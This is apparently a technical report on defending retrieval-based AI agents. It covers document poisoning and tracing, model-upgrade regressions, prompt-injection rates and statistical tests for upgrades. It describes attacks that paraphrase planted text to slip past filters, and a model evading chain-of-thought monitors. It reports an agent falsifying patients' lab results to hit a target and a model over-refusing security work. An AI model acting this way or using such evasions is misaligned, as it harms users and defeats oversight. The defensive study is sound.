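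RobustRAG's 31% is hard to explain. PoisonedRAG's texts filled nearly all five places, so the attacker should usually have won the vote, as happened in Wei and colleagues' tests. The two groups may have implemented the defence differently. Its settings also matter. In a 30-question test on Natural Questions, Bin Munir and colleagues raised its accuracy from 23% to 37% by changing one threshold.

TrustRAG did best against false answers, but it reduced accuracy on questions unaffected by an attack. In the benchmark's test of an attack called Phantom, the search almost never returned the planted texts, so the questions were effectively clean. The undefended system answered 99% of them correctly, compared with 82% with TrustRAG and 84% with RobustRAG. If accuracy fell as much in the accounts-payable assistant, about one correct answer in six would become an error or a refusal even when there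 was no attack.

### Results from late 2026

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of increasing the number of planted documents. They mixed three attack methods, so the planted documents looked less alike than those from a single attack. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions, with five documents retrieved.

| Defence | Accuracy with nothing planted | 1 planted | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
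| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79% | 22% | 32% | 41% | 55% | 64% |
| InstructRAG | 26% | 12% | 10% | 18% | 41% | 50% |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

RobustRAG's failures rise steadily, whereas in the voting example they jump at the third planted document. A steady rise would be expected if many clean passages don't contain the answer. InstructRAG's 26% accuracy without an attack shows why the clean run matters. The same method reached 87% with GPT-4o, so a defence that works with one model may be unusable with another.

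ShieldRAG did best here, but its lead over TrustRAG is modest. With 100 questions, part of the gap between 5% and 13% could be chance. On GPT-4o, with one attack method at a time, attacks succeeded 0% to 7% of the time against ShieldRAG and 0% to 8% against TrustRAG. ShieldRAG was a few points more accurate on most tests, but it took nearly five times as long as an undefended system, while TrustRAG took about twice as long.

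Both also draw on the model's own knowledge, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of these questions correctly with the search off. When Wei and colleagues removed the ShieldRAG step in which the model writes out what it already knows, attack success with five planted documents rose from 5% to 14%. That increase understates the dependence, because the model could still use its knowledge when it wrote the final answer. Results could be much worse for a private policy library, because the model probably wouldn't already know what the documents say.

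In the main test of TRIS, published in September 2026, the grouping and wording checks together cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. An attack counted as successful if the system's answer contained the false one. The wording check alone cut the rate on Natural Questions to 4%, so the test mostly shows that a filter can catch planted texts that open by repeating the question.

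The result also depends on retrieving many passages. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time despite TRIS. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable grouping of so few passages. Five planted texts can also fill all five places, leaving no genuine passages.

A paper comparing TRIS with TrustRAG found no clear winner, but its TrustRAG figures should be read with caution. It describes TrustRAG as ranking documents by a learned trust score, whereas Wei and colleagues describe it as grouping and comparing documents, so the two papers may have tested different defences under the same name.

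### Attackers who know about the defence

The benchmark used existing attacks that were not adapted to the seven defences. Wei and colleagues likewise tested TrustRAG, RobustRAG, InstructRAG and Astute RAG only against attackers who didn't know about them. The low figures for TrustRAG in both studies therefore apply to uninformed attackers. RobustRAG's certificate also covers informed attackers, but only if the number of poisoned passages stays within the certificate's limit.

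TRIS lost much of its protection when the attacker knew its design. Bin Munir and colleagues paraphrased the question at the start of each planted text instead of repeating it. Nearly all the texts still reached the top 50 results, and the wording check caught almost none of them. With the grouping and wording checks on, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA. The consistency check cut the Natural Questions rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. They didn't test an attacker who also knew which second embedding model TRIS uses, and they call this kind of gap their most important remaining limitation.

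ShieldRAG did better against an informed attacker, though a fairly limited one. The attacker used GPT-4o to rewrite the planted documents, giving it their word-overlap scores and the limits the filter accepts. With up to ten rewrites per question on HotpotQA, the average number of planted documents that got past the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 out of five, and attack success rose from 20% to 27%. The attacker never saw the system's final answers and didn't write documents aimed at the second search.

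Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask against an attack that spreads its added words throughout a document, an obvious way around a defence that cuts documents into pieces. They also trained a language model to write fluent documents that the search would return. They trained it using the search's similarity scores, not the defences' decisions, so it wasn't trained to beat the defences. They argue that beating RAGPart would take embeddings of unusual size, which a separate check could detect.

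A company testing its own system should give the attacker the defence's settings and a fixed number of attempts, then report how the attack's success rate changes with each attempt. A defence that fails after the attacker rewrites the attack once gives little protection against anyone who can practise on a copy of the system. If the system uses a reranker, the test should include an attack tuned against one, like that of Yang and colleagues.

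### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When someone reports a wrong answer, the company needs to find every document that could produce it. If it removes only the five that the model received, other planted documents may move up the results.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracing method called RAGOrigin. It needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the collection, but no access to the inner workings of the model or the retriever.

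1. Rank the collection by similarity to the question and divide it into groups of, say, five texts.
2. Have the model answer from each group in turn, and stop once half the groups tested have failed to give the wrong answer. If the first group gives it and the second doesn't, the search stops at ten texts.
3. Score each of these texts on its similarity to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. Put the three measures on a common scale and average them.
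4. Split the texts into two clusters by score and treat the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

In the main tests, with nine attacks on five collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. After the researchers deleted the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded 0% or 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight large graphics processors. The researchers also tried three attacks designed with full knowledge of RAGOrigin, such as adding genuine text to dilute the planted text. Against these attacks on Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still missed almost none of the planted texts and flagged at most 4% of the genuine ones.

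An older method, RAGForensics, asks a language model which texts support the wrong answer. It worked well on planted false facts but missed 79% of Phantom's texts on Natural Questions, because instructions in those texts misled the model doing the checking.

RAGOrigin's accuracy figures apply only when poisoning caused the wrong answer. Its last step always divides the texts into two clusters, so it labels some texts as poisoned even if the model just made a mistake. The same step can also miss poisoned texts. When the researchers limited the search to the five retrieved texts, it missed 48% of those planted by the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, probably because nearly all five were planted and the split put some of them in the clean cluster. A legitimate but outdated policy page could also get a high score. Someone still has to read the flagged document and find out who uploaded it.

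*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that checks for poisoning before the model answers. It finds words that strongly influence the model and recur across the retrieved documents. These words often reveal the answer the attacker wants. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. When at least three honest documents supported the same answer, false alarms rose to 39%, although that test had only 17 questions. TRACE would probably miss a single planted document like the contractor's waiver, because it looks for repetition. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models don't usually offer.

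An attacker may plant a sentence in a page that is otherwise correct. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a way to find it by replaying the original request with one retrieved passage hidden at a time. The software identifies the passage that most affects the wrong answer, then repeats the test on sentences and phrases inside that passage. If the contractor had slipped the waiver into the genuine page on bank changes, the company could remove that sentence and keep the rest of the rule.

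This method examines only the passages given to the model, so it can miss planted documents further down the ranking, which RAGOrigin is designed to catch. It also depends on a log, made when the agent answered, of the question, the full text given to the model, the identity and position of each passage, and the answer. Document names alone aren't enough, because someone may have edited the documents since then.

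## What can get worse when the model is replaced

The success rates quoted so far for attacks and defences were measured on particular models and may not hold when the model changes. For example, the InstructRAG defence kept ordinary answers accurate with GPT-4o but not with Llama 3.1 8B. These models are very different, but a company can have a milder version of this problem when it moves its agent to a new model release.

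### Safeguards that fit one model

Engineers build agents largely by trial and error. They add an instruction, a filter or a check for each mistake the model makes, so the agent is tailored to the model they started with. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, says executives often assume that a newer model will give better results and are often wrong.

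The fit between instructions and model matters for safety as well as quality, because an instruction that prevents most harmful actions by one model may do very little for the next. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how it tested the model, OpenAI ran agents in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with and without a "confirmation policy" that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 6.8% to 4.3% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. It cut data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8% for Sol and made no real difference for Astra (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). Astra was safer than Sol with or without the policy, so the upgrade did no harm in these tests.

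Whenever Claude Code read a file, it used to add a reminder for the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder because it no longer gave a measurable benefit with any model in Claude Code, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8.

An upgrade can also weaken safeguards outside the model, such as monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A company that relied on such a monitor would have lost some of its ability to notice bad behaviour after upgrading, even though the new model behaved better.

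A replacement model can also cause more ordinary problems by changing the output format. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) compared seven Claude models, from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, on 25 programming prompts. Code for database queries and logins stayed fairly stable, but output for tasks that required structured data did not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing lists of items. If the accounts-payable assistant's software checks each draft by reading the account number from a fixed field, an extra layer could hide the number from the check. The payment would then stop or go through depending on how the software handles an empty field.

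The study is too small to rank the models. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt by hand three to five times on Claude's website, which doesn't show exact version names, and set their pass marks by intuition. They describe individual failures but give no failure rates. Some prompts passed on one run and failed on the next with the same model, so some of the apparent differences between versions may be due to chance.

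In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost none. In the same group, 45% said their company either reworked the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. The survey covered performance in general and didn't separate out safety, so it doesn't show how many of these companies checked whether their safeguards still worked.

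### What pinning prevents

A model can change under an agent in four main ways:

- The company chooses a new one, for quality or price.
- The provider points an alias at a newer release.
- The provider withdraws the old model.
- The provider changes how it runs a model without changing the name.

Pinning a model version keeps the agent from changing when the provider points an alias at a new model, and it lets the company choose when to upgrade, but the provider can still withdraw the pinned version. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. A company that had pinned Fable 5 would have had to replace it at once, with little time to test a substitute unless it had already done so.

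Even when a customer pins the model version, other parts of the system between the request and the answer can also change. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic described three bugs that had affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change by customers. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place, and another put stray characters into answers. In Chishti and colleagues' own tests, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They suspect the provider made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation explains the result equally well.

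Sometimes a request goes to a different model by design. *Behold Mythos!* explains that classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and that the software can be set to pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets a message when this happens, but if the agent is working unattended, there may be nobody to read it. In the red-team study of these two models, attacks worked about twice as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. Text in a supplier's email might trigger the switch, so an assessor should include some flagged requests in the test.

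According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also planned to make Fable 5 less helpful with some requests about developing advanced AI by quietly altering the requests or steering the model's answers. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism. The plan was narrow and Anthropic had disclosed it in advance, but the model's name would have stayed the same.

Published scores can become outdated when a model is updated. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

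Companies can cause this themselves by using a router, software that picks a model for each request, often to save money. Marshall reports that some customers of Tetrate, which sells one, no longer care which model they get. An assessor who tests an agent behind a router has to find out which models the router can choose and test all of them, or restrict the choice for sensitive tasks.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can pin its version most firmly, because nobody else can alter or withdraw its copy. But pinning any model preserves its weaknesses along with its strengths, and some newer models resist attack much better.

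### How an average hides losses

A behavioural regression is a case that the old model handled correctly and its replacement does not. An average score can rise while regressions pile up, because gains elsewhere cancel them out:

change in correct cases = newly right − newly wrong

Suppose the old model handles 900 of 1,000 test invoices correctly and the new one handles 940. The new model may have fixed 50 cases and broken 10, or fixed 100 and broken 60. The average is the same either way, but in the second case the new model fails on a fifteenth of the invoices the old one handled correctly. If the broken cases include invoices with forged bank details, the upgrade is bad for this agent even though the average rose.

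Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to predict which problems a new model would fail after the old model had solved them. The August 2026 study covers five updates within a model family, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. All five new models were better on average, by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the HumanEval problems included in the analysis.

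Some candidate warning signals measured how sure one model was of its answer, and others measured how much the two versions' outputs or internal states differed. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen regression gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case that stayed correct, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 0.82 to 0.85 on questions the old model had answered correctly. A company often doesn't know which questions those are, and on all questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions' word probabilities added useful information more often, but not for every update. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single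 one.

Difficulty didn't reliably predict which answers would break either. On MMLU-Pro, they tended to be those the old model had been least sure of, but this link was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. In a sixth comparison, Llama 2 to Llama 3, the link was reversed on MMLU-Pro. Sheng and Lu treat that pair as a boundary case because Llama 3 was so much stronger that the two hardly count as neighbouring versions.

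Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model caught 29.4% of the regressions in one test and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other tests it caught a similar or larger share of regressions without a clear gain in accuracy, because the old model also failed on some requests that the new one handled correctly.

All the models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and answered single questions, so the results may not carry over to a large model running an agent. Most of the signals also require access to a model's internal calculations, which closed providers don't give. Nobody can pick out the few supplier emails worth retesting for the accounts-payable assistant, so the company has to run its important cases on both models.

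### When the same instructions suit a newer model less

Many of the defences described earlier use a language model as a judge, to score a new memory entry or drop a suspicious document, and an upgrade can change that judge too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama on a related task, grading from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the instructions fixed and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

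The models graded passages under two sets of instructions. UMBRELA asks for a grade directly, while EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of prepared questions, then turns the ratings into a grade. On the 2019 test collection, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.80% to 35.63% under UMBRELA and raised it from 38.95% to 45.06% under EXAM. The upgrade therefore clearly hurt or modestly helped agreement depending on the prompt, and a company couldn't have predicted which from a general benchmark of the two models.

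The study also counts individual grades that an older version got right and a newer one got wrong. For the GPT upgrade under UMBRELA, the rate of these regressions was 28.0%. The figures fit if that is a share of all grades, in which case GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of its predecessor's correct grades wrong. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades, but that can't be right, because losing 28% of those would have lowered overall agreement by at most 17 points, and it fell by more than 20.

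Under UMBRELA, Llama 3.1 agreed with the humans far more often than Llama 3 did, but its regression rate of 6.7% means it misgraded more than a quarter of the items Llama 3 had graded correctly. Small updates caused fewer regressions, with a rate of 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times on one collection to check whether random variation had caused the changes. Average agreement varied by less than 0.1%, so the averages are stable, but individual grades could still have flipped from run to run and cancelled out. Some of the smaller regression rates may therefore include noise.

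Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnose regressions in its own model family. Under UMBRELA, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31.3%). Under EXAM, it was applying too strict a threshold (33.3%), and in another 18.3% of cases the model reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. They checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a memory filter that reasoned correctly but gave contradictory grades would be hard to debug from its explanations, because they would look fine.

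### Breaking rules to meet a target

An agent can also do harm without an attacker when following a rule would make it miss a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios built around this conflict. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called this a correction of data errors. The accounts-payable assistant would face similar pressure if a manager told it to get every invoice out by Friday and a supplier wasn't answering the phone.

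Each scenario has two versions. One orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only makes clear that a lot depends on reaching it. Li and colleagues ran nine newer models and their predecessors from 2025 on all 40 scenarios. A panel of four language models judged whether each agent had deliberately broken a rule.

| Model family | Old version | New version | Misconduct, old | Misconduct, new | Change in points |
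| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 4.1 | 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B | 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 | 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6 | 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M | 2 | 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max | 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
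| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Misconduct fell in five model families and rose in four. Of these changes, only the rises for Grok and GPT are too large to put down to chance. But the average severity of misconduct clearly fell for Gemini, GLM and MiniMax, so those newer models seem to do less harm even if they break rules about as often.

The GPT comparison skips several releases between 5.1 and 5.5, so it can't show which one made things worse. Grok was already bad enough to need supervision, but a company that had tested GPT-5.1 and found almost no misconduct would have had good reason to feel safe. GPT-5.5 broke the rules more than three times as often as GPT-5.1.

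These percentages aren't reliable estimates for a real workplace, because Li and colleagues designed the scenarios to tempt the agent, used no human judges, and ran every model in the same simple software. Small differences in the task also had a large effect. Across the models, agents manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal that required nearly the same statistical work. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave when paying invoices.

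### Prompt injection in developers' own tests

System cards give the most direct evidence on whether successive models resist hostile text. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026) cover three releases. The table shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking. "Computer use" means operating a computer through its screen, and the safeguards are mainly probes, which are small detectors for signs of an injection.

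| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, model alone | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding, with safeguards | 0.43% | 2.09% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, model alone | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 0.61% | 5.11% | 0.25% |
| Browsing, model alone | 40.0% | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| Browsing, with safeguards | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well than Opus 4.7 in coding and computer use, but better in browsing. Anthropic reported the decline and wrote in its summary that its safeguards close the gap in practice. Yet with the safeguards on, attacks in computer use still worked about eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. For coding, the company accepted a slight decline in return for fewer false alarms.

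The browsing result may also overstate Opus 4.8's robustness, because professional testers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them. In coding, the size of the decline depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Without safeguards, individual attempts succeeded more often against Opus 4.8, but with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the attacker broke 24 with Opus 4.7 and 23 with Opus 4.8.

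A customer may not have these safeguards. Anthropic says the probes are on by default in most of its own agentic products. The commentator cozypet writes in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is* that developers who call the model directly don't get them by default. A company that calls the model directly should use the "model alone" rows until it has confirmed what its own service includes.

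Opus 5 then reversed the decline. With no safeguards on either model, its attack success rates were 8 to 13 times lower than those for Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the coding attacks on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself would probably do better. The 0% for browsing comes from stronger safeguards than the earlier card used, and the same safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.08%.

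Other Anthropic upgrades brought both improvements and regressions. From Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, the success rate of injection attempts in coding fell from 12.71% to 0.31% without safeguards, but Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 wrongly refused more legitimate security work. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the success rate in browsing rose from 5.9% to 29.7% without safeguards. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, so a buyer who saw only that benchmark would have missed the regression in browsing.

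OpenAI's models also improved, though there was little change between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Gray Swan's test, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against Sol, according to Anthropic. OpenAI reports that on a larger set of attacks, the success rate fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's two figures differ because the attacks differ, so numbers from different cards aren't directly comparable. Astra was also tested with safeguards switched on, which may account for part of the drop.

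In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, a post on the blog of the testing company Promptfoo, Zang says that one customer's resistance to injection fell from 94% to 71% after a move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The post attributes the drop to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally, including planted ones. That explanation is plausible and easy to test, but the post is only a reason to run the test, because it doesn't give the number of trials or publish the customer's test cases, and Promptfoo sells the kind of testing it recommends.

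All these system-card tests use hostile instructions. They don't measure whether a new model is more or less likely to accept a false account number.

### A new model with old memories

A replacement model usually inherits the notes its predecessor saved. This can create a risk that neither model has alone. Suppose the old model saves 90% of forged bank notices but uses only 5% of the saved ones without asking. The new model saves only 5% but uses 80%. If the assistant always finds the relevant note, a test that starts with an empty memory gives these results:

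- old model: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%
- new model: 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%

The old model saved the notices that arrived before the upgrade and the new model reads them, so the rate for those notices is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, even though the upgrade looks slightly safer.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 used the false memories they fetched about equally often, so upgrading from one to the other would have changed little. The versions Gadgil and colleagues tested differed much more. GPT-5.5 usually installed the unsafe package, which GPT-5.2 never did, but it no longer printed the private key.

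In both studies, the researchers wrote the planted text themselves. Neither study had an old model build up a memory over weeks of ordinary work and then gave that memory to its successor. The upgrade comparisons didn't do this either. Li and colleagues' test environment has no long-term memory. Sheng and Lu tested separate questions, as did Yu and colleagues.

The missing step could matter because models write different kinds of notes. In Leong's tests, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 saved the attacker's address only as part of a security warning. A successor model that tidies up old notes might shorten the warning but keep the address.

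A company can test this on its own agent before it switches models. It has the old model process a mailbox containing a forged notice, then gives the old and new models separate copies of the resulting memory and asks each to draft the next payment. It should repeat the drafting step with copies of the agent's real memory, since some existing notes may be harmless only because the old model asks before using them.

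## Deciding whether to accept a new model

A company choosing between two models learns most by running both on the same cases. Before running them, it should write down a rule for turning the results into a decision, because in nearly every upgrade the new model does better in some ways and the old model in others.

### The procedure

1. Keep everything except the model the same, including the instructions, tools, search settings and whatever scores the results.
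2. Collect past failures, fresh attacks and ordinary work.
3. Load realistic documents and memory, including notes that the old model wrote.
4. Set a pass mark for each kind of harm.
5. Run both models on every case several times.
6. If the new model passes, give it a small share of the real work.
7. Keep a way back to the old model.

Running the new model with the old instructions first shows what the model alone changes. A new model often needs different instructions, so the company can then adapt them, but it has to test the adapted agent as well, since that is the one it will use. The effect of an upgrade also depends on the software around the model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a test of coding agents, one agent's score rose over twice as much as the others' after the same upgrade. Another company's good experience with a model is therefore weak evidence that it will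 work well in a different agent.

Past failures are most useful as test cases when the company has since fixed them, because they show whether the fix still works. If the old model still fails a case, the new model can only match or beat it, so a test of only such cases would favour any replacement. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a small, fixed set of core tasks and earlier failures, and rerunning it after any change to the model, the prompts or the retrieval ranking, and after major updates to the documents.

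In Chishti and colleagues' example of pass marks, more than 95% of a coding assistant's database code must pass the tests, all its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may contain a security violation. They leave open how to choose such figures and how many runs are enough. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) offers a principle for choosing the figures, in which harms with a defensible price go into a cost calculation, while severe harms get a fixed limit on their probability that no saving elsewhere can offset. A company can also set such a limit for a harm that has a price, which would suit wrong payments.

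### A worked comparison

Suppose the company runs the accounts-payable assistant on 500 security cases. The old model fails 20 and the new one fails 22.

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model passes | 465 | 15 | 480 |
| Old model fails | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 478 | 22 | 500 |

The new model fixes 13 old failures and introduces 15 new ones, so 28 outcomes (5.6%) changed even though the total number of failures rose by only two. *AgentDevel* (2026) bases its decisions about releasing new versions of an agent on the counts of fixes and new failures.

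McNemar's test checks whether the changes lean clearly in one direction. It ignores the 472 cases where the models agree, because they can't show which model is better. If the models are equally safe overall, the 28 changes should split roughly evenly. With b new failures and c fixes, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 13)² / 28 ≈ 0.14

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, which would take a split of at least 20 to 8. The p-value is about 0.71, so the test gives no evidence of an overall difference.

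Now suppose all 15 new failures are wrong payments and none of the 13 fixes concerns payments. The company should refuse the upgrade, because better answers about travel expenses don't make up for sending money to a thief. It could still use the new model for work that can't lead to a payment.

The statistics support the refusal when the payment cases are tested separately. With so few changes, the company needs the exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates the probability directly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this version when fewer than 25 outcomes have changed. A split of 15 to 0 gives a p-value of about 0.00006.

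The company should define the payment group before the test, because anyone who looks for something that 15 failures have in common will probably find it. If the company notices the pattern only after the test, it can check it with new payment cases and should keep the old model for payments in the meantime.

### What the drift statistic counts

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of how much behaviour changes between version t of a system and the next:

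D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's normal work, and g is the type of outcome a version produces, such as an answer, a refusal, a referral to a person or an authorised action. Testers estimate D on a fixed set of test cases.

Suppose that passing a case always means asking the clerk and failing it always means drafting the payment. Then D is 28/500, or 0.056. D is much more informative than the difference of two in the totals, and the company also gets a list of 28 cases to read.

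D doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. If the new model had broken 28 cases and fixed none, D would be the same. Abbas and colleagues accept this and use D only to find requests that need inspection. They also note that D misses a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both models draft a payment but the new one uses a forged account number, D counts no change. They therefore recommend scoring correctness separately. D also gives a trivial change the same weight as a serious one. And a test set full of attacks can't show what share of ordinary requests would change.

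Random variation can also produce drift. Suppose the old model has a 20% chance of failing each of 50 cases and always gives the same result on the other 450. Two runs of that model would disagree on an average of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the 50 cases, or 16 of them, so D would average 3.2% even without an upgrade. The company should first compare the old model with itself to see how much of the 5.6% could be random variation.

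### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

McNemar's test measures how surprising the results would be if the two models were equally safe. Results from a small or noisy evaluation are rarely surprising, so if a company accepts every upgrade that shows no significant difference, testing less makes approval easier.

A confidence interval shows how much the 500 cases leave open. The new model's failure rate is 0.4 percentage points higher, with a standard error of

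√(15 + 13 − (15 − 13)²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.06 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1.7 points better to 2.5 points worse. The old model fails 4% of the cases, so the new one could plausibly fail more than 1.5 times as many.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new model is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The company first chooses a margin, the largest increase in failures it will accept. It approves the upgrade only if the upper end of the interval is below that margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a review. In the example, the upper end is 2.5 points, so the new model fails even with the 2-point margin.

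*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents on 100 tasks, with and without a cheaper controller handling some of the steps. For agents running on Kimi, the observed change in success was within the 2-point limit, but the interval extended to a drop of 5 points.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how often two release rules would accept a harmful update. In their example, the update lowers a score by 20 points when the company tolerates a drop of 5, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. A rule that releases the update unless the test detects harm would release it 56% of the time. A non-inferiority rule, which requires the test to show that any drop is within the tolerance, would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

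They also simulated an update tested on 32 groups of cases, one of which had become 2.2 points worse, just over the 2-point tolerance. The first rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. The first rule wouldn't necessarily miss larger declines as often. But it released the harmful update more often as the number of groups grew, up from 92.7% with one group, because the usual correction for running many tests makes harm harder to detect in each test.

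*AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a drop that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This definition avoids alarms over trivial changes, but a company would be wrong to treat the absence of such a regression as a pass.

Non-inferiority tests need a lot of data. If the two models are equally safe and 5.6% of outcomes change between them, the company would need about 4,400 cases for an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin. Requiring the new model to pass on every group of cases makes passing harder, because a good model may fail on one group by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, with about 36 examples of each digit, the procedure went back to the old model every time, even in a series where further training had raised average accuracy.

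For the accounts-payable assistant, a few groups would be more practical than dozens. The company could allow no new failures on a short list of essential payment cases, then set a narrow margin for payments as a whole and a wider one for everything else.

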